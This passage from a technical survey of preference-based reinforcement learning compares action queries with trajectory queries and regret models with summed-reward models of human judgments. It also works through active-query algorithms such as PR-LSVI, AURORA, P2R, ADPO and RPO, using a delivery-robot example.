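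*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) raises a related problem for learning from clips. It distinguishes the optimal advantage, $Q^*-V^*$, from $Q^\pi - V^*$, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the behavior. A method that ignores this difference can wrongly treat a mediocre policy's choices as optimal.

### What depends on foresight

The main objection to action queries is that labelers have to predict consequences they can't see, but this requirement also lets some action queries succeed where trajectory comparisons fail. In the earlier example of a shortcut with a one-in-ten chance of an accident, trajectory comparisons could hardly show whether the penalty for an accident was 10 points or 20. The shortcut is half a point better than the safe route if the penalty is 10, and half a point worse if it is 20.

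An action query at the fork asks the labeler directly whether to take the shortcut. A labeler picks the shortcut 62% of the time if the penalty for an accident is 10 points and 38% of the time if it is 20, so a hundred answers are almost always enough to tell which penalty is correct. But the labelers have to know how often accidents happen. If the true penalty is 20 and they wrongly believe that accidents occur on one trip in twenty, they will favor the shortcut, and more answers will only make the robot more confident in the wrong choice.

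*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) separates what people want from what they believe. In its model, a person judges a clip by the reward during the clip plus $V(s)$, the reward they believe will follow from the final state $s$. A wrong belief then shows up in $V$ and need not distort the estimated reward. The optimal-advantage model has no such term. If labelers wrongly think that a waiting robot will still make its delivery, that model can fit their answers only by treating waiting as good.

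### Do people look ahead?

The best evidence comes from comparisons of short clips. Most work assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by regret instead, which for a clip is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed:

$$\text{regret}(\text{clip}) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

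Under the regret model, the probability of preferring one clip to another is the logistic function of how much lower the first clip's regret is. When clips are one step long, this is the same as the model behind action queries, while the summed-reward model compares only immediate rewards.

One of their examples compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the second, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped, losing a little reward. The summed-reward model ranks the first clip higher, while the regret model ranks the second higher, as most people probably would.

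To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Players earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a point or two. Participants steered the vehicle themselves before comparing clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

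| Model | Average log loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model was modestly better. Its loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answer a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. Answers of "same" account for part of the remaining loss, since no model can do better than a coin flip on them. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the vehicle's position more, which shows more directly that they were taking the future into account.

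The choice of model also affected what the vehicle learned. The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model with small sets of answers, but both did so every time with large sets. The summed-reward model achieved this only with a second batch of clips collected specifically to help it. Without that batch, its policies were worse than acting at random.

Knox and colleagues designed the game so that people could easily spot bad moves but would struggle to find the best one from most positions. That makes the result more encouraging for action queries, which ask people to choose between two given moves. Still, the participants knew the exact rewards and could see the whole map. The result is much weaker evidence about a labeler who has to guess whether a change to a database will cause trouble in a month.

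### Can training or wording help?

If people don't judge the way the algorithm assumes, the designer could try to change how they judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of doing this with a similar delivery game.

Showing people the regret or the summed reward of each clip moved their answers toward the measure they were shown. This isn't practical, because calculating either measure requires the reward that the designer is trying to learn. Teaching people to calculate one of the measures also moved their answers toward it, as long as they then labeled the same game.

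The training carried over less well to a new game. In a spaceship game, people trained to add up rewards shifted toward that model, but people trained to calculate regret didn't shift toward regret. The researchers suspect fatigue, and the regret group did report more trouble concentrating. That group also had less room to improve, because untrained people already fit the regret model better than the other group fit the summed-reward model after training. With only ten people per group, the lack of a measured effect is weak evidence that there is none. The regret-trained group's answers did lead to near-optimal policies more often than untrained people's answers.

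Changing the wording of the question had small effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers toward summed reward by a statistically significant amount, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly toward regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither alternative wording significantly increased agreement with its intended model.

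For action queries, the sensible approach is to ask which action is the better decision and let people answer intuitively. Showing them the facts they need, such as the time left and the odds of an accident, probably also helps. Asking them to calculate advantages is likely to tire them.

### An advantage is not a reward

The regret and summed-reward models have the same form, a sum along the clip passed through the logistic curve. So if people judge by regret and the designer fits a summed-reward model, the learned reward will approximate the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. If the fit is exact, a policy that maximizes the summed advantage in the original environment is also optimal under the true reward, because the optimal advantage is never positive and is zero for the best action.

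Learned advantages can become wrong when the environment changes. With five steps, the optimal advantage at the occupied bench is 0 for squeezing past and −1 for waiting. If the owner gives the robot six steps, it can wait for the person to move and still deliver the parcel, which earns 2 points, while squeezing past earns 1. The old advantages still rank squeezing past higher. If the robot had learned the reward weights instead, it could plan again and would wait. REGIME-action learns only advantages, so any change like this requires new labels.

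One can learn a transferable reward from action queries by fitting the reward weights $\theta$ so that the advantages they imply match the answers. Every change to $\theta$ changes the optimal policy, which would normally mean planning again. Knox and colleagues avoid this by storing a set of policies and the expected features that each would collect from every state. For any $\theta$, the value of a stored policy is then the inner product of $\theta$ and its expected features, and the highest of these values approximates $V^*$. They replace the maximum with a smooth average so that gradient methods can adjust $\theta$.

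At the bench, squeezing past and then delivering has features $(1,0,1)$, and waiting has $(0,0,0)$. An answer therefore gives information about the sum of the weights on deliveries and close passes, just as a comparison of the two finished trajectories would. As long as the best continuation doesn't change with $\theta$, the designer can use the ordinary design matrix with these feature differences. All steps also share one set of weights, so the designer no longer faces $H$ separate problems. The drawbacks are that the fit may not be concave and the approximation is only as good as the stored policies.

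### Comparing steps of a language model's output

For a language model, the distinction between actions and trajectories depends on how the designer divides the text. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action, the episode has a single step. There are no later steps for the labeler to predict, so an action query is the same as a trajectory query. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most preference training of language models uses this single-step view, in which the differences between preference models largely disappear.

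*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a response against the best one they can imagine, and proposes a training method based on regret. But if both responses answer the same prompt and each counts as one action, the imagined best response is the same for both and cancels out. The regret model then predicts the same preferences as a reward model, so we can't use these comparisons to tell which model describes people correctly.

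Alternatively, each token can count as an action and the text so far as the state, which makes a whole response a trajectory. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt. Knox and colleagues show that the regret and summed-reward models are identical for complete trajectories under these conditions.

The models differ when the labeler compares unfinished work. In a step-level comparison, the labeler chooses the better of two next steps for the same text, such as two possible lines in a proof or two possible commands from an agent. Individual tokens are too small to compare, since hardly anyone could say whether "the" or "a" leads to a better proof.

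Suppose a solution has ten steps and goes wrong at the third. A comparison of complete solutions shows only that this one lost, so a reward model needs many such comparisons before it can identify which steps caused the losses. A comparison at the third step locates the mistake directly. But the labeler has to read everything up to that step, so labeling it takes more than a tenth of the effort of labeling the whole solution. A step-level label is also harder to give when a strange-looking step turns out to be the key to the proof.

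*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, learning from a single reward for the whole trajectory takes exponentially more data than learning from a reward at every step. It also gives an algorithm for outcome feedback that is efficient when some distribution covers the states well enough, and extends it to preferences. The exponential gap is proved for numerical rewards, so it doesn't establish how much people's judgments of a language model's steps would help.

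When finished answers are easy to check, the designer can replace some of the labeler's foresight with rollouts. The model completes the solution several times from each candidate step, and the designer compares how often it succeeds. If one step leads to a correct answer in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, the difference is 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.2, so ten attempts per step aren't enough to be sure which is better. The results also depend on what the current model does next, so a good step will look bad if the model can't follow it up.

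### Choosing the query type

The choice depends mostly on whether labelers find it easier to judge results or decisions.

| Situation | Better starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to judge, but the best next move isn't | Trajectories | Labelers don't have to predict anything |
| Rewards build up over many steps and mistakes are easy to repair | Actions | The gaps stay small |
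| Chance matters and labelers know the odds | Actions | The answer reflects the risk, not one lucky or unlucky outcome |
| The environment is likely to change | Trajectories, or actions used to fit a reward | The agent can plan again |
| Labelers have very different skills or habits | Trajectories | Each might imagine a different continuation |
| Long outputs contain a few decisive mistakes | Steps | The labels show where the mistakes are |

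A small trial is worth running before spending the whole labeling budget. The designer collects answers to a hundred action queries, plays out both actions from each state with the best available policy, and asks about the finished trajectories. If outcomes are partly random, each action needs several runs, and the labeler should see all of them. If the action and trajectory answers match about as often as two labelers agree on the same finished pair, the labelers' foresight isn't the main problem, and the designer can choose whichever query gives more information per hour of labeling. If they match much less often, the labelers are probably misjudging the consequences, or the policy used to play out the actions is worse than they assumed. Showing them a few of the disagreements and asking what they expected to happen should reveal which it is.

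## Deciding during learning whether to ask

An agent that learns while it works gets a new pair of trajectories or actions to compare in every round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that asking a person about every pair is impractical. Many of the answers would also teach the agent little, because later pairs resemble earlier ones. The agent can skip a query and act on what it already knows, but it needs a rule for deciding when an answer would be useful enough to ask for.

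### PR-LSVI

Wu and Sun give such a rule for linear MDPs in their algorithm PR-LSVI. Each round has six steps:

1. **Fit the reward** to the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. **Add noise to the weights.** Draw weights from a normal distribution centered on the fit, with covariance $\nu^2V^{-1}$. Here $V$ is the design matrix of the pairs that people have compared, and $\nu$ sets the amount of noise.
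3. **Plan with noisy values.** Work backward from the last step, estimate the future reward of each action by least squares, and add noise to these estimates too. Where the agent has almost no data, use the largest possible future reward instead.
4. **Run two policies**, the best one for the noisy estimates and the one from the previous round.
5. **Decide whether to ask.** Draw two weight vectors from the distribution in step 2 and compute the reward difference between the two trajectories under each. Ask only if the two results differ by more than a threshold $\epsilon$ on average over many such draws.
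6. **Update.** Add the pair to $V$ if a person compared it. Either way, use the new policy's trajectory to improve the estimates of where actions lead.

The noise makes the agent explore. In the earlier example, the delivery robot always took the path and could never learn the penalty for grass. Under PR-LSVI, it would sometimes draw a low penalty and try the lawn, which looks better than the path if the penalty is below 1/6 of a point per grass step. Suppose the robot knows the other weights and estimates the penalty at 0.5. If the noise in the grass weight has a standard deviation of 0.3, the robot tries the lawn in about 13% of rounds. Once more answers reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, it tries the lawn in about 0.04% of rounds.

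Adding noise to the weights encourages exploration and keeps the reward a sum over steps, so the agent can still plan one step at a time with ordinary dynamic programming. A bonus for uncertain trajectories would also encourage exploration, but the agent couldn't plan this way because the bonus isn't a sum over steps.

Wu and Sun suggest estimating the disagreement in step 5 by sampling. For normal noise it also has an exact formula:

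$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\langle\theta_0-\theta_1,\,x\rangle\big| = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\,\nu\,\|x\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

So the agent asks whenever the norm of the feature difference exceeds a fixed cutoff. The greedy rule uses the same norm to rank pairs in a pool.

Take $\nu = 2$, which matches the sampling error of nearly even comparisons, and start from $V = I$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the robot asks about squeezing past versus crossing the lawn 128 times and then stops. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, it stops after 32. Neither set of answers provides much information about squeezing past versus waiting, so the robot still asks about that pair when it comes up.

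### Why the new policy runs against the previous one

The alternatives are to use two runs of the new policy, which become too similar to compare, or a fixed old opponent, which soon loses almost every time. A fixed opponent also adds to the regret every round. A robot that used staying at the depot as its opponent would lose 1.5 points per round on that run alone, or 15,000 over 10,000 rounds.

The previous policy improves along with the new one. Its loss in each round is the new policy's loss from the round before, so Wu and Sun only have to bound the new policy's regret and double it.

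The proof also requires the opponent to be independent of the current round's noise. Given this independence, the noise has some constant probability of making the new policy's estimated lead over the old one at least as large as the best policy's true lead, so the agent is optimistic often enough to keep exploring.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe a bandit method from 2024 that also keeps one option from the previous round. Its regret bound grows at least as fast as $T^{3/4}$, so keeping an option isn't enough by itself to get the usual $\sqrt T$ bound.

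### What skipping costs

Wu and Sun prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \lesssim \epsilon T\sqrt d + d^3H^{5/2}\sqrt{(\kappa+B^2)T} + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}(\kappa+B^2)^{3/2},$$

$$\mathrm{Queries}(T) \lesssim \frac{d^4(\kappa+B^2)^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The first regret term comes from skipping queries, since an agent that leaves disagreements of size $\epsilon$ unresolved can lose about $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in every round. The other two terms come from learning and would remain even if the agent asked every time.

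The query bound looks loose. The formula for the disagreement implies that each query multiplies the determinant of $V$ by at least $1+\pi\epsilon^2/4\nu^2$. The theorem sets $\nu^2$ to about $d(\kappa+B^2)$, so the elliptical potential argument gives roughly $d^2(\kappa+B^2)/\epsilon^2$ queries. With ten features and $\kappa+B^2 = 10$, that is a thousand times fewer than the theorem's bound.

The regret bound is too large to be useful in practice. With ten features and five steps, the last term is over 17 trillion even for the smallest possible κ, while the agent can lose at most 10 points per round. Still, the theorem shows that a single algorithm can have low regret, skip queries and run in polynomial time. Wu and Sun say that PR-LSVI is the first algorithm for preference feedback that is computationally efficient and has guaranteed sublinear regret, even when there are only finitely many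 states.

### PbTS

For rewards that aren't linear, Wu and Sun replace the added noise with Thompson sampling. Their algorithm, PbTS, keeps one posterior over rewards and another over transition models. In each round, it draws a reward and a transition model, finds the best policy for them, and runs that policy and the previous round's to get a pair of trajectories. It asks for a comparison when two rewards drawn from the posterior disagree about the pair by more than $\epsilon$ on average.

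The regret, averaged over the prior, is again about $\epsilon T$ plus terms that grow with $\sqrt T$. For the number of queries, Wu and Sun prove two bounds, and the smaller one applies. Leaving out everything but $\epsilon$, $T$ and the eluder dimension, they are

$$\frac{\dim_2}{\epsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sqrt T\,\dim_1}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $\dim_2$ is the usual eluder dimension, and $\dim_1$ is a version that sums absolute differences instead of squared ones and is never larger than $\dim_2$. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound with $\dim_1$ is smaller only if $\dim_1$ is less than a tenth of $\dim_2$.

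Drawing from the posterior is the difficult part in practice. Wu and Sun suggest bootstrapping, which means training several models on resampled data and treating them as posterior samples. As with the ensembles described earlier, the agent will stop asking too soon if the models are too similar.

### AURORA

PR-LSVI requests comparisons until it has determined the size of a reward difference. But to make a single decision, the agent only has to identify the best action. Sekhari and colleagues base their algorithm AURORA on this weaker requirement. AURORA handles contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a situation, chooses one of $m$ actions, and then sees a new situation that doesn't depend on that choice. AURORAE, described earlier, extends AURORA to whole episodes.

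In each round, AURORA does the following:

1. **Keep the plausible functions.** Each function in the class predicts by how much one action is better than another. Discard those that are too far, in total squared difference, from the running predictions on the pairs people have compared.
2. **List the candidates.** For each remaining function, find the best action in the current situation.
3. **Stop if only one candidate remains.** Take that action and don't ask.
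4. **Otherwise ask about two candidates.** Draw both at random. Give every candidate the same chance at first, and once the accumulated uncertainty passes a limit, favor actions with high estimated rewards.

As before, let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference between the best and the second-best action, here called the margin. If two candidates remain, some plausible function ranks another action at least as high as the truly best one, although the true difference is at least $\Delta$. The plausible functions therefore disagree by at least $\Delta$ about that pair. The eluder dimension limits how often this can happen, so the learner eventually stops asking. Leaving out $m$ and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

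$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\lesssim\min\Big\{\sqrt T,\ \frac{\dim_E}{\Delta}\Big\},\qquad \mathrm{Queries}(T)\lesssim\min\Big\{T,\ \frac{\dim_E^2}{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

The learner doesn't have to know $\Delta$. At the occupied bench, squeezing past is worth 1 point more than waiting. After about 20 answers, the estimated difference is two standard errors above zero. The robot still knows the difference only to within about half a point, but it can stop asking because the better choice is clear. If the difference were 0.1 points, reaching the same confidence would take about 1,600 answers.

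The guarantee still holds when a few situations have tiny margins. Sekhari and colleagues prove a version in which the query bound grows with the square of the number of rounds whose margin is below a cutoff, and the analysis can use whichever cutoff gives the smallest bound.

AURORA's rule suits decisions the agent can make one at a time. PR-LSVI's rule is safer when the agent also needs to know how large the differences are, as in the earlier example of a shortcut that risks an accident.

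### The trade-off between regret and queries

Sekhari and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that guarantees regret of order $T^{1-\beta}$ on all problems, for some $\beta$ up to 1/2, must make at least on the order of $T^{2\beta}$ queries on some problem. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt T$, however many queries it makes.

For $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, ignoring constants, the limit works out as follows:

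| β | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3/8 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 10,000 |

A tenfold reduction in regret takes a hundred times as many queries. In the last row, the learner asks in every round.

This is because, even with only two actions that differ by $\Delta$, a learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ answers to tell which is better. With far fewer answers, it is close to guessing and may lose around $\Delta T$ in total. To guarantee regret of $T^{1-\beta}$, a learner must detect differences as small as $T^{-\beta}$, which takes about $T^{2\beta}$ answers.

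PR-LSVI and PbTS achieve this trade-off. Setting $\epsilon = T^{-\beta}$ gives regret of order $T^{1-\beta}$ with $T^{2\beta}$ queries, so only the dependence on features, episode length and κ could still be improved.

A problem with a clear margin avoids the worst case because the hard problem's margin shrinks as the number of rounds $T$ grows. For $\beta = 1/2$, the hard problem's margin is about 0.01 with 10,000 rounds and 0.001 with a million. At a margin of 0.01, labelers prefer the better action 50.25% of the time. In most real tasks, the margin doesn't shrink just because the agent runs for longer. With a margin of 0.2 and an eluder dimension of 5, AURORA's bounds are about 25 for the regret and 625 for the queries, ignoring constants, whether there are 10,000 rounds or a million.

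However, the proof multiplies the query bound by $3136m^3$ and further factors. With two actions, this turns 625 into more than 15 million, so the theorem guarantees no saving over asking every time until the run is longer than that. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that even with a fixed margin $\Delta$, any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ needs on the order of $m/\Delta^2$ queries on some problem.

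### Using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm

PR-LSVI and AURORA are new algorithms, but a designer may already have one that works well with numerical rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how to keep it. They put an interface called P2R between the algorithm and the labelers. Whenever the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, P2R takes the following steps:

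1. **Check for a stored answer.** If the same trajectory has come up before, return the same reward.
2. **Compare the plausible rewards.** Consider every reward function that fits the answers so far, and compute how much better each rates the trajectory than a fixed baseline, which the agent recorded at the start by acting at random.
3. **Answer without a person if they nearly agree.** If these values all lie within $2\epsilon_0$ of each other, return any one of them.
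4. **Otherwise ask.** Have labelers compare the trajectory with the baseline $m$ times, convert the share of wins into a reward difference, return it, and discard the reward functions that no longer fit.

Suppose the delivery robot's baseline is a trip on which it waited at the bench, for a total reward of 0. The algorithm requests the reward for squeezing past. If 73% of labelers prefer squeezing past to the baseline, P2R returns $\log(0.73/0.27)\approx 1$. The empty-bench trip and the lawn crossing also need labels. These three differences determine all three weights, so P2R can then compute any other requested reward without more labels. Estimating all three differences with a standard error of 0.1 each takes about 1,900 labels in total, however many rewards the algorithm requests.

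Let $g$ be the largest reward error the algorithm can tolerate and $d$ the eluder dimension of the reward class, allowing for an unknown constant. Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs no more rollouts than it would with true rewards, and that it needs on the order of $\kappa^2d^2/g^2$ labels. About $d$ trajectories trigger questions, and each needs about $\kappa^2d/g^2$ labels.

The label count therefore doesn't depend on how long the algorithm runs, but it can be large. Wang and colleagues work out an example with $S$ states and $A$ actions in which labelers judge single state–action pairs by immediate reward. The algorithm needs about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes and $\kappa^2H^2S^2A^2/\epsilon^2$ labels. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the labels far outnumber the episodes unless episodes are extremely long. If the reward depends on only ten known features, the label count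 falls by a factor of a million because, as with REGIME, the reward is much simpler than the environment.

The fixed baseline is a weakness because a good trajectory may beat a random one almost every time, and measuring such a large gap takes far more answers. PR-LSVI avoids this by updating the opponent. P2R's guarantee assumes that the $m$ answers about a pair are independent, so the designer should send the pair to $m$ different people instead of asking one person repeatedly. They can all answer at the same time, and the algorithm pauses only about $d$ times.

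Changing the algorithm can reduce the dependence on $d$. Wang and colleagues modify OMLE to learn directly from comparisons. The modified version's label count grows in proportion to $d$, compared with $d^3$ when OMLE uses P2R. But it requests labels in every round, so its label count also grows with the difficulty of learning the transitions.

### Active queries for language models

A language model can produce far more responses than AURORA could list, and AURORA's query bound grows with the cube of the number of actions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2025) remove this dependence for linear rewards. Their algorithm, APPO, draws one response at random, then finds the response whose reward, by an optimistic estimate, exceeds the first's by the most. If the norm of the difference between the two responses' features is at or below a threshold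 $\Gamma$, APPO doesn't ask and leaves the policy unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the optimistic response with one drawn from the current policy, asks for a comparison, and updates the policy.

The regret is of order $d^2/\Delta$ and the label count is of order $d^2/\Delta^2$, provided $\Gamma$ is about $\Delta/\sqrt d$. The error in an estimated reward difference is at most the norm times the confidence radius, which is about $\sqrt d$. With this $\Gamma$, the error on a skipped pair is smaller than the margin, so the response that looks best is the best. Unlike AURORA, APPO requires $\Delta$ in advance. The regret excludes the randomly drawn response, which is reasonable only if users never have to rely on that response.

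For actual training, Ji and colleagues use a different rule in a method called ADPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model's probabilities imply a reward for each response. ADPO asks for a label if the implied rewards of two responses differ by no more than a threshold. Otherwise, it trains on the preference the model predicts, called a pseudo-label.

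Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, taking labels from an existing data set instead of asking people during training. They scored the model by its average result on three benchmarks of reasoning and truthfulness.

| Method | Threshold | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all labels | – | 62,000 | 62.80 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | not stated | 34,000 | 62.90 |
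| ADPO | 1.0 | 13,000 | 65.58 |
| ADPO | 1.3 | 16,000 | 65.88 |
| ADPO | 1.5 | 21,000 | 65.67 |

Skipping alone saved almost half the labels without lowering the score. The three-point improvement came from the pseudo-labels, and about three quarters of it came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA. In two tests of open-ended answers judged by GPT-4 models, ADPO did slightly worse than DPO. On a second model, ADPO used 3,652 labels instead of 6,751 and did better than DPO in both kinds of test.

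The comparison with 62,000 labels also overstates the saving. DPO's scores had nearly stopped improving after 15,000 to 30,000 labels, depending on the benchmark, so a designer could have saved many labels just by stopping early.

Unlike APPO's rule, ADPO's measures the difference in implied reward between two responses. That difference may be small because the responses are equally good, in which case another label adds little information. The model can also wrongly predict a large difference between two unfamiliar responses, and ADPO will then train on that mistake without requesting a label.

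Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) separate these two kinds of uncertainty in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They train a reward model on pairs of responses, then compute how far a new pair is from the training data, using a design matrix of the network's features weighted by the slope of the choice curve. Pairs whose distance exceeds a threshold go to a slower, more capable language model that reasons before it judges. The reward model handles the rest, including close calls on pairs that resemble the training data, where a second opinion would rarely help.

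With the same number of calls to the judge, this rule gave more accurate preferences than sending pairs at random and improved the trained model more. The potential gain is large on difficult pairs. On the hard part of one benchmark, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time and the judge DeepSeek-R1 78.9%. Unlike with AURORA, the calls don't become rarer as answers accumulate, because Xu and colleagues use the judge to supplement the reward model rather than improve it.

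Other methods focus on which pair to ask about. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) picks the response with the highest sampled reward, then chooses a rival that is either strong or highly uncertain, with an adjustable weight between the two. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) selects pairs with a neural reward model and proves that the worst-case suboptimality shrinks like $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$ after $T$ labels, where $\tilde d$ is an effective number of features. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* notes that most methods pick prompts uniformly at random and argues for choosing them carefully when the budget is small. A designer can add a threshold to any of these methods, so that the learner skips the query when even the best available pair would be too uninformative.

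### Setting the threshold

A designer who can put a price on labels can start from the trade-off. Suppose a label costs as much as losing $c$ points of reward. Ignoring constants, a threshold of $\epsilon$ loses $\epsilon T$ points and uses $1/\epsilon^2$ labels, so the total cost is $\epsilon T + c/\epsilon^2$. It is smallest at $\epsilon = (2c/T)^{1/3}$. For 10,000 rounds, this gives:

| Cost of a label, in points | Threshold | Points lost | Labels |
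|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 270 | 1,360 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 580 | 290 |
| 10 | 0.126 | 1,260 | 63 |

At the best threshold, labels add half as much to the total penalty as skipped queries do. The total grows like $T^{2/3}$. Ji and colleagues cite the same rate from a 2023 analysis by Tucker and others of bandit problems in which observing a reward incurs a penalty.

The real constants are unknown, so the table can't replace a pilot run. The designer can start with a high threshold and wait until the agent has almost stopped asking. Halving the threshold should then roughly quadruple the total number of labels. If the pilot used 150 labels at a threshold of 0.4, a threshold of 0.2 would need about 600. A longer run justifies a lower threshold, because the agent has more rounds to benefit from what it learns.

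For rules like ADPO's, Ji and colleagues recommend trying several thresholds on a small part of the data. In their experiment, scores barely changed between thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5, so a rough search was enough. They tested thresholds from 0.2, which used 3,200 labels, to 4.0, which used 58,000. About 6,000 labels were enough to match DPO, and at the highest thresholds the results moved back toward DPO's.

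If the threshold is too low, the agent keeps asking questions whose answers no longer affect what it does. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.02 would make the robot ask 12,700 times whether squeezing past is better than crossing the lawn, although about 70 answers are enough to tell. The designer will see a high query rate long after the policy has stopped changing.

If the threshold is too high, the agent stops asking for comparisons early and keeps a poor policy. This is harder to notice than a threshold that is too low, because a low query rate looks like success. Accuracy on the queried pairs doesn't show how accurate the model is on the skipped ones, since the rule selects pairs the model is uncertain about. The designer should therefore send a random 5% of the skipped pairs to labelers and compare their answers with the model's predictions. With 200 answers, the standard error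 of the measured accuracy is about three percentage points.

With the threshold of 1.3 in Ji and colleagues' data, the model should give every pseudo-label a probability of at least 79%. By late in training, 76% of the pseudo-labels (33,488 of 43,904) agreed with the data set, so the model was somewhat overconfident. A threshold chosen for the accuracy these probabilities imply would therefore have been too low for ADPO, which asks more questions when the threshold is higher.

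If errors on the skipped pairs are larger than predicted, the designer can lower a PR-LSVI threshold and see whether they shrink. If they don't, the model is probably missing a feature, such as noise in the earlier example. PR-LSVI will never query two deliveries that differ only in that feature, whatever the threshold. AURORA can fail in the same way if its function class doesn't contain the truth, because it may settle on one wrong action and stop querying. Only randomly chosen queries can reveal these mistakes, so the designer should keep sending them even after the agent has stopped making its own.

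## Selecting batches of queries at a feasible computing cost

REGIME has to find the least covered pair among all pairs of policies. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are about a million deterministic policies and 550 billion pairs of them. Ordinary planning can easily choose among the same million policies because it never has to compare them one by one, but the search for the least covered pair has no such shortcut.

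### Why the best pair is hard to find

Dynamic programming can pick the best action in each state separately only because a policy's value is a sum of rewards over the steps, but the norm of an expected feature difference isn't such a sum.

Suppose half of a robot's trips start at a north gate and half at a south gate, and the robot can turn left or right at each. A left turn changes some feature by 1 and a right turn by −1.2, while the opponent's trips always leave the feature at 0. Turning left at both gates gives an average difference of 1, and turning right at both gives −1.2, which is larger in size. Turning left at one gate and right at the other gives −0.1. The better turn at the north gate therefore depends on the turn at the south gate, even though no trip passes through both. A search that changes one gate at a time can get stuck on turning left at both, because changing either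 turn shrinks the size of the difference from 1 to 0.1.

We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies form a convex set, and the expected features are linear in them. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a linear function over this set. The norm is convex, and maximizing a convex function is hard because it can have local maxima at many corners of the set, each of which corresponds to a deterministic policy.

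Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, encountered this problem with an agent that receives one numerical score per trajectory. Their optimistic algorithm has to maximize estimated value plus a multiple of such a norm. They note that this is convex maximization, which is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite this as proof that the search is intractable even with finitely many states and known transitions. However, Efroni and colleagues show only that the problem belongs to a class that is hard in general, which doesn't prove that this particular problem is hard.

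Selecting policies can also be computationally hard, as a one-step example shows. The agent starts at a random node of a network and assigns it to group A or group B. Each link in the network has its own feature. At one end of the link, A contributes +1 and B contributes −1, and at the other end the signs are reversed. The contributions cancel on average if both ends are in the same group, and add up otherwise. With the initial design matrix $\lambda I$, the policy with the longest expected feature vector is therefore the one that splits the most links between the groups. Finding it is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. Searching for a pair of policies is no easier, because the best opponent reverses every choice.

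The difficulty grows with the number of features. The norm can be written as

$$\|x\|_{V^{-1}} = \max_{\|\theta\|_V\le 1}\langle\theta, x\rangle,$$

and for any fixed $\theta$, finding the policies with the highest and lowest $\langle\theta,\phi(\pi)\rangle$ is ordinary reinforcement learning. With three features, a designer could try ten values for each weight and solve a thousand such problems. With 20 features, the same grid would have $10^{20}$ points.

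### RPO

Randomized Preference Optimization, or RPO, is the algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues. It tries one random $\theta$ per round instead of searching for the best one:

1. **Fit the weights** to the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. **Draw a reward.** Sample weights from a normal distribution with covariance $\beta_t^2V_t^{-1}$. Center it on the fitted weights to keep regret low, or on zero to explore as widely as possible.
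3. **Solve it.** Give the sampled reward to any standard reinforcement learning algorithm and take the policy it returns.
4. **Compare.** Run this policy and the previous round's policy, and ask a person which trajectory is better.
5. **Update** the design matrix with the observed feature difference.

After the last round, the exploring version averages the fitted weights from all rounds and returns the best policy for that average.

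Suppose the exploring version draws weights of $(-0.4, 0.9, 0.3)$ for deliveries, grass steps and close passes. The delivery robot then crosses the lawn, which is worth 2.3 under these weights. If the next draw is $(-0.7, -0.5, 0.2)$, staying at the depot is best, with a value of 0. The labeler compares crossing the lawn with staying at the depot, the pair that REGIME also selected first.

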